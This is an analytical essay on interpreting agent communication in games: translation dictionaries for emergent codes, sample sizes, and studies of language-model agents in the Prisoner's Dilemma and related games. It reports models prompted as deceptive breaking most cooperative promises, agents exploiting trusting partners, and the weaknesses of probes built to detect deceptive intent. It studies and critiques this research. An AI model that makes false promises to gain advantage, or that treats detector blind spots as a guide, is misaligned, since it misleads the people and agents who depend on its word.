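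Lipinski and colleagues suggest that picking parts at random may have produced combinations the agents would never use. In English, for example, people pilot a plane but not a car, even though "pilot" and "drive" both mean operating a vehicle. If so, some entries may be correct in the combinations the agents do use and fail only in the test.

The messages the receiver understood best were also the rarest. They made up about 1 per cent of the agents' distinct messages, and the situations they describe made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the data. A reader who saw only the 90 per cent figure would greatly overestimate how much of the language the dictionary explains. A dictionary could also cover every message and be wrong about most of them, so accuracy and coverage mean little unless they are reported together.

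The researchers also chose the dictionary's settings to maximise this same accuracy, from 54 combinations of thresholds and limits on how many numbers one part could stand for. If someone tested 54 useless dictionaries on 100 rounds each, the average score would be 20 per cent, but the best would probably reach about 29. This effect is smaller in larger tests and can't explain a score of 90 per cent, but it could matter for scores close to chance. It is therefore safer to choose the settings on one set of rounds and report accuracy on another.

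This test does not carry over directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lipinski's receiver had a right answer to find, but a selfish B defects in a single round whatever the message means, so we cannot tell from its move what it understood. The test would work with payoffs like those in Aumann's example, where C is the best reply to C and D is the best reply to D. With those payoffs, a B that understands and believes the message should cooperate.

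### Matching beliefs

All of these tests start from a gloss already proposed. Andreas and colleagues chose the gloss by finding the human phrase that comes closest to giving a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation as the agent's message does. Their method needs records of people playing the same game as the agents, including the words they sent each other.

Call the speaker's situation x_a, what the listener already sees x_b, and the message z. The belief that the message produces is then:

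β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

To compare an agent's message z with a human phrase z′, they average the distance between the two beliefs:

q(z, z′) = average over situations of Σ β(z, x_b) × log [ β(z, x_b) / β(z′, x_b) ]

The sum, taken over the speaker's possible situations, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the beliefs are identical. The average gives most weight to situations in which both the message and the phrase are likely. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

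In the 1,000-round log, A played C after 95 per cent of its m1 messages, 50 per cent of its m2s and 23 per cent of its m3s. This example takes A's planned move as its situation, and assumes that people cooperate 90 per cent of the time after writing "let's work together" and 20 per cent of the time after writing "you asked for it". The method translates m1 as "let's work together", because its distance is 0.017 to that phrase and 1.34 to the other. It translates m3, with distances of 1.25 and 0.003, as "you asked for it". The distances for m2 are 0.51 and 0.22, so it also becomes "you asked for it", even though A cooperates after half of these messages. The method always returns the nearest available phrase, even if the match is poor, so a dictionary should print the distance beside each entry.

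Belief matching works well even with phrases that people rarely use. A conventional translation method would translate z as the phrase people most often write in the situations where the agent sends z. If nearly everyone writes "let's work together" whatever they intend, this method would translate all three messages that way, whereas belief matching can still find the rare phrase that fits m3.

Andreas and colleagues tried the method on three games. In the first, a speaker had to identify a colour, and in the second, a photograph of a bird. The third was the driving game with two cars at a crossing. They recorded nearly 400 driving games between paid volunteers, with more than 2,000 messages, and kept 100 games for testing. To check whether a translation led to true beliefs, they gave a listener the translated message and two possible situations, and asked which one the speaker had been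 in. The listeners for translations into English were mostly simulated people. Their choices matched those of real people 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for birds and driving.

Belief matching beat the conventional method in all three games. In one case, listeners identified colours slightly better from the agents' translated messages than from people's own words. Driving was much harder:

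| Driving game: correct guesses about the speaker's situation | From agent to person | From person to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random translation | 50% | 50% |
| Conventional method | 45% | 45% |
| Belief matching | 57% | 61% |

Without translation, agents guessed correctly from other agents' messages 85 per cent of the time, and simulated people did so from real people's messages 77 per cent of the time. A translation that raises accuracy from 50 to 57 per cent conveys some information, but an engineer could not rely on it to diagnose a near miss.

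When an agent drove with a recorded person, 67 per cent of games succeeded with either belief matching or the conventional method, and 64 per cent succeeded with random translations. Most of the success evidently didn't depend on understanding the messages, so the success rate was a poor test of the dictionary.

Andreas and colleagues also proved a bound for an idealised cooperative game with rewards between 0 and 1. If the distance between a message and its translation is at most D, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) of the expected reward. The bound is rather loose, since a distance of 0.02 allows a loss of 0.2 and a distance of 0.5 allows the loss of the whole reward. It also assumes that the players share a reward, which selfish players in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't.

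In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players usually see the whole history. If the speaker's situation consists only of past moves, the listener already knows it, so no message can change the listener's belief about it. The distance between any two messages is then zero, and every phrase counts as a perfect translation of every message. The method works only if the situation includes something private, such as A's planned move.

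The beliefs in the formula are those of an ideal listener who knows how the speaker uses its messages, not measurements of B. A's messages can have excellent translations by this standard even if B ignores the channel, so belief matching needs a separate test of whether B responds.

### A test for [10, 15] and [20, 33]

Liu suggested that [10, 15] might mean "feigning defection to ultimately cooperate" and that [20, 33] might mean waiting to see before cooperating. Someone with Liu's trained networks could already test whether B distinguishes the two by replacing one with the other in B's input. Both sequences make A play C, so the swap leaves A's move unchanged. If B's chance of playing C changes, the two are not synonyms for B.

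That experiment can't test the two proposed strategies, because in Liu's game the first symbol of a message fixes the sender's move. Testing them would require a game that separates the message from the move. A would send a message, B would reply, and then each would choose C or D using a network separate from the one that writes its messages. Both of an agent's networks would receive the last few rounds as input. Each agent would learn from its own payoff, and after each round there would be a 90 per cent chance of another. An occasional random slip, say one move in 20, would keep one-sided rounds from disappearing.

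These agents would have to learn a new code. They might never send [10, 15], or might use it before defecting. The experimenter should therefore pick two common messages that usually precede C and use them in place of [10, 15] and [20, 33]. The result would apply to the new agents and would show only indirectly what Liu's agents were doing. If the new agents always defected, no message would precede C, and the test could not be run.

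| Hypothesis | What the experimenter changes | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The two messages are synonyms | Delivers one in place of the other after the same history | B's chance of playing C differs, or A's choice between them depends on the history |
| [10, 15] feigns defection | Delivers it, a known "defection" message and a known "cooperation" message after the same history | B responds to it as it does to the "cooperation" message, or A usually goes on to defect |
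| [20, 33] means "wait and see" | Changes B's reply before A moves | A's move depends no more on B's reply than it does after [10, 15] |
| The two report different histories | Changes B's last move in A's record | A chooses between the two messages as before |

The test of feigning needs known messages for comparison because nobody can ask B what it expects. If B treats [10, 15] like a message that usually precedes D, and A then plays C, the gloss passes the test. But B may simply not have learned yet what the message predicts. To check this, the experimenter could train B for longer while keeping A fixed, and see whether the misunderstanding persists. A also has no obvious motive to feign defection, since it scores more when B cooperates, and expecting A to defect gives B no reason to cooperate.

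Translating [20, 33] as "wait and see" implies that B's reply affects A's move more after [20, 33] than after other messages. Suppose that after [20, 33], A plays C 90 per cent of the time when B replies with a "cooperation" message and 40 per cent of the time when B replies with a "defection" message. If the figures after [10, 15] are also 90 and 40, then A responds to B's replies in the same way after both messages, and [20, 33] has no special connection with waiting.

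The history test is easier to interpret here than it was for message 7, because both messages usually precede C. If A sends [10, 15] after B has cooperated and [20, 33] after B has defected, the messages can't differ by forecasting different moves. "You cooperated" and "you defected, but I forgive you" would then be better glosses than either of Liu's.

### How many rounds it takes

An experimenter with access to the networks can run some of these tests without sampling. Given a history and a message, B's network outputs the probability of C, so the experimenter can read the effect of a swap exactly and repeat the test over many histories. Sample size matters when the experimenter can see only the moves, or when the result depends on how a game unfolds.

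Suppose A seems to follow through on [10, 15] by cooperating 90 per cent of the time, and on [20, 33] 80 per cent of the time. The usual standards are a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of rounds needed for each message is roughly

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the two standards. With 0.9 and 0.8, this gives about 200 rounds per message. Telling 90 per cent from 70 takes only about 60, but telling 90 from 85 takes nearly 700.

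Supporting the synonym hypothesis takes more data than refuting it, because failing to find a difference in a small sample proves little. The experimenter should decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. By the same standards, showing that two rates of about 90 per cent lie within 5 percentage points of each other takes around 620 rounds per message. Zhang and Emu allow for this by sorting results into positive, negligible and inconclusive.

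These figures assume independent rounds, but rounds of a repeated game are rarely independent. If each game lasts ten rounds and the correlation between rounds of the same game is 0.1, the required number of rounds rises from 200 to 380. Making more comparisons also raises the chance of at least one false positive, which reaches 64 per cent with 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level.

More rounds from the same two agents only make the dictionary for those agents more certain. A claim about what a training method tends to produce needs several separately trained pairs, each counting as one observation however long it plays. For the composed messages in Lipinski's test, for example, a researcher who had trained only the best pair would have reported 78 per cent instead of 30.

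## When the message is already in English

Language models can message each other in English while playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a message like "I will cooperate" needs no translation. An analyst still has to check whether the sender then cooperates.

### Three personas and one vocabulary

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of the language model Gemma-3-12B play each other for 30 rounds with the textbook payoffs, and the players were not told how long the game would last. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, so a player could not tell whether its partner's defection was deliberate.

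The prompt also gave some players a persona. Benevolent players were told that they cared about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive. Deceptive players were told that they were self-interested and might consider misleading the opponent. Neutral players were given no persona line. Each pairing of personas played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

The order of events matters for interpreting the messages. A player first reasoned privately and declared its move. The program then reminded it of that move and asked for a one-sentence message, which the partner received at the start of the next round, together with the record of the moves just played. A message could therefore explain the last move or forecast the next one, but it arrived too late to warn the partner about the current one. (The rules shown to the players wrongly implied that messages came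 before moves.)

The researchers sorted the messages by searching for word patterns, so even English messages went through a kind of dictionary. Some messages would be hard to fit into a dictionary that allowed only one word for each. In one game, two neutral players defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote "I'm playing Defect this round" and added that it hoped for cooperation from then on. Both cooperated in round 18.

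| | Neutral | Benevolent | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in a message about the sender's next move | 0.49 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Cooperative signals that the sender broke | 1.1% | 0% | 84% |

The first row gives the mutual information between a message and the sender's next move, given the moves just played. The neutral and benevolent players' messages provided a good deal of information about that next move beyond what the last round's moves provided.

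A player can lie every time without producing a value near zero, which Tirapongprasert and colleagues treat as a sign of lying. If a player always announced the opposite of its next move, its messages would be as informative as an honest player's. The deceptive players' messages were uninformative because they hardly varied. These players promised cooperation in 89 per cent of the rounds in which they defected and in 75 per cent of those in which they cooperated. That is close to what Aumann's argument predicts for a sender who gains from the partner's cooperation whatever the sender plans to do.

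It is less clear that the honest players' messages were promises. The printed prompt for choosing a move includes the past moves and the partner's last message, but not the player's own earlier messages. Unless the program also kept the earlier conversation, a player had no record of what it had said. Its messages could still be good forecasts of its next moves, because the same persona and history shaped both.

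### A gloss needs a speaker and a context

The three personas cooperated after about 99, 100 and 16 per cent of their cooperative signals. If an analyst pooled equal numbers of these signals from each persona, the translation "I will cooperate" would be right about 72 per cent of the time. An operator who relied on that figure would trust two of the personas too little and the third far too much.

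Adding the speaker's name to the entry would help, but the same speaker can use words differently in another game. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had four players share a supply of apples, which ran out if too few players stopped harvesting to clean up pollution. Deceptive players claimed to be cleaning in 43.1 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested, and the false messages helped them in this game. One deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without, because the others could not exclude it from the benefits of their cleaning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner can retaliate, deceptive players earned less than the other personas against every type of partner.

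*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences between games. Groups of five language models made private plans, announced their moves, and then chose their actual moves. In one game, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements, usually by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4 per cent, but it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. An analyst who knew only these rates could not tell which model was cooperating.

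Claude-Opus-4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round of that game and 6 per cent in the second, so a translation based on the first round would have been out of date by the second. In a game where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort, the same model never broke an announcement.

The effect of a message also depends on who receives it. When one Llama player joined four Claude players in the restaurant game, it earned an average of 0.02 per round and they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, as if their announcements were commitments, but the others ordered the expensive one anyway.

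A mismatch between an announcement and a move isn't always a lie. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models departed from their announced moves in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, but the experimenters had written the announcements for them. In most of these cases, the models' reasoning did not mention that they were breaking a promise.

Recent history can reverse a message's effect. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, gave four small models standardised messages about either mutual benefit or the sender's own interests, and measured how likely the receiver was to switch moves between rounds. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability of switching differed between the two kinds of message by 11.90 percentage points after the partner had made the more cooperative move, and by 24.32 points in the opposite direction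 after it had not. Averaging over both histories would have hidden most of these effects.

### Are "tit-for-tat" and "grim" glosses too?

To describe how players behaved over a whole game, Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared them with the strategies in Axelrod, a software library for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They replayed each game's history to the strategies and counted how often each strategy's move matched the player's intended move. Without messages, neutral players most resembled unforgiving variants of Tit For Tat, such as Hard Tit For Tat and Two Tits For Tat. With messages, they were closer to Forgiving Tit For Tat. Deceptive players resembled a strategy of always defecting, with or without messages.

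These names are also glosses, since the method returns the best match from a list that people wrote, even if that match is poor. Two entries can also be very hard to tell apart. Two Tits For Tat defects if the partner defected in either of the last two rounds, and Hard Tit For Tat defects if the partner defected in any of the last three. They disagree only when the partner's latest defection was exactly three rounds ago. If a partner defects at random in 10 per cent of rounds, that happens about twice in a 30-round game.

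Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem more openly in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They checked which of four simple strategies fitted each of 20,000 records of ten-round play, and recorded separately whether exactly one fitted, several did, or none did. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, for example, always cooperating and tit-for-tat fit equally well. They call the result a resemblance and do not claim to have identified the strategy a model uses.

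Researchers also choose how many strategies to put on the list. *Playing Against the Machine* estimates how common six strategies were among people playing against an AI, and cites another study that used 24. The paper reports a shift from grim trigger towards unconditional cooperation when players could send messages in every round instead of only before the game. But both strategies cooperate until the partner defects, so only games that contained a defection can provide evidence of the shift.

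Players have the same difficulty as analysts. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a companion paper from the same team, a reasoning model played against fixed strategies and was given the last ten rounds. By the end of its reasoning, it had correctly identified unconditional cooperation in 87.8 per cent of cases, but grim trigger in only 20.7 per cent.

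The probability of returning to cooperation after a round of mutual defection can be measured without naming any strategy, so it is better evidence that messages made neutral players more forgiving. It was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. The persona name "benevolent" also describes those players' prompt much better than their play. They intended to cooperate in only 33 per cent of rounds with messages and 28 per cent without.

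### "Deceptive intent", or the next word?

If messages and moves leave a gloss in doubt, one could look for further evidence in the sender's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained one to distinguish planned betrayals from accidental ones.

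They used 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive player promised to cooperate. In 1,236 of these, the player had chosen to defect. In the other 25, it had chosen to cooperate, but the program changed the move to defection. The probe read the activations at the point where the player declared its move, before the program changed any moves.

The researchers scored the probe by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen case of one kind higher than a randomly chosen case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUC was 1.00, so it correctly ranked essentially all of the 25 × 1,236 = 30,900 possible pairs of an accidental and a planned betrayal. A classifier given facts from the prompt, such as the persona and both players' defection rates, scored 0.76, equivalent to ranking about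 23,500 pairs correctly. One given only the message text scored 0.65.

AUC is a sensible choice when one kind of case is rare, because a classifier that called every betrayal planned would be right 98 per cent of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5. But AUC does not make up for having only 25 accidental betrayals. Even if a probe classified all 25 correctly, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A probe can also have an AUC close to 1 and still miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979, but when set to raise false alarms on only 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 18.9 per cent of the cases it was meant to detect.

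Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the activations encode "deceptive intent". I think it's more likely that the probe is detecting the move the player is declaring, because the player declared "Defect" in every planned betrayal and "Cooperate" in every accidental one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that a language model computes its next word from the activations at the latest position in the text. Those activations must therefore contain the information that determines that word. A probe at this position should also be able to separate the two moves almost perfectly in an honest player, or in one that can't send messages.

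The timing also favours the plainer explanation, because the researchers recorded the activations before the player had written its message. The activations might have contained a plan to make a false promise, but the comparison does not test for one. An operator could distinguish the two kinds of betrayal by the declared move, without the probe.

The prompts had the same wording in both groups, and the classifiers given the prompt's facts or the message did much worse than the probe. This is the strongest evidence for the paper's interpretation, since the probe is therefore unlikely to have relied only on the prompt. But the declared move is still the obvious difference between the groups. The paper lists the player's "decided action" among the facts given to the weaker classifier, which is puzzling. If that meant the move before the flip, the classifier would have had the answer and should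 also have scored 1.00, so it presumably meant the move after the flip.

Other experiments show how easily a probe can pick up the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained the same kind of probe to identify either the candidate answer a model was about to mention or the answer it would finally give. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle, the probes identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time and the final answer 22.1 per cent of the time, little better than the 18.6 per cent expected by chance. With another model, task and type of probe, however, the final answer was easier to identify than the next candidate, so activations can sometimes reveal a decision before the model states it.

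A perfect score is also possible without deception. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports AUCs of up to 1.000 for predicting a model's answers to ordinary questions from activations recorded before the model began to reason.

A researcher could test for deceptive intent by comparing defections with and without a false promise of cooperation. Deceptive players promised cooperation in 89 per cent of the rounds in which they defected, so the other 11 per cent should include some defections without a false promise. If a probe could distinguish the two kinds before the player wrote its message, the declared move could not explain the result. The probe might still be detecting something that merely accompanies deceit. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that existing deception probes often gave false alarms on sarcasm and on lines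 that a model was only reciting or translating.

Researchers can also change the activations and see how the player's behaviour changes. Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave this to future work, but Lorè and colleagues did it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found the direction in a model's activations that separated messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones, then removed the component along it whenever the model chose a move. Doing this in one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B raised the rate of switching between moves from 6 to 70 per cent. But the two kinds of message also favoured different moves, so the direction might represent a move instead of a policy. The researchers also did not check whether removing a random direction would have had a similar effect. They call theirs a "policy-content direction" and add that the name describes how they constructed it, without implying a unique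 interpretation.

### One word in a stag hunt

English words can greatly increase cooperation when players have no reason to mislead each other. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different language models play a Stag Hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3. Without communication, the cooperation rate was 0 per cent. When each player could broadcast one word before choosing, it rose to 96.7 per cent. The word "stag" made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

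Two differences from the Prisoner's Dilemma make the word credible in this game. A player who expects the others to hunt the stag does best to join them, because that earns 10 points instead of 3. And a player who plans to hunt a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them into hunting the stag, whereas a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains from the partner's cooperation.

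Players in a Stag Hunt lack confidence that the others will hunt the stag. Hunting it is worthwhile on average only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30 per cent. If the three choose independently and with the same probability, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to hunt it. Four broadcasts of "stag" can give the players that confidence.

The same researchers also tried one-word messages in a game where players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other. When the pot was multiplied by 1.6, each token contributed returned only 0.4 to its contributor. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the maximum, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. When the pot was multiplied by 4, contributions reached 100 per cent and payoffs rose. At that rate, however, a contributor gets the whole token back, so players no longer gain by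 keeping their tokens and the messages don't have to overcome that temptation.

### A label that fits only some inputs

Researchers also use English words to label parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model labels each feature by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly and writing a short description, such as "political leaders". A dictionary of messages is made in much the same way, by summarising the cases in which each message occurs.

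*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether such labels hold when the same content appears in another form. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is convenient because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert between them without changing a word. Karne selected features of the model Gemma-3-27B that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the sentence's content. Karne then counted how often these features failed to activate for other versions of the sentence.

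| Version of the sentence | Failures in layer 16 | Failures in layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the later layer, the features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as English paraphrases. Part of that gap arises because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. The features also failed 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script, which the selection can't explain because the two Serbian versions have exactly the same words. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except the Cyrillic one.

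In a manual check of some of the features that failed, the labels were mostly accurate for the texts that activated the features most strongly, so an analyst who looked only at those texts would have had no reason to doubt the labels. Karne notes that a related feature may take over when one fails, so the model may not have lost the content. But someone who relied on a single feature to flag the sentence would still miss it.

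The gloss "I will cooperate" could pass a similar check on neutral players and then fail on deceptive ones, even though both wrote the message in English. The "deceptive intent" probe got its perfect score on one model playing one persona in one game, so anyone using it outside the original experiment would need to test it with other models, prompts and games.
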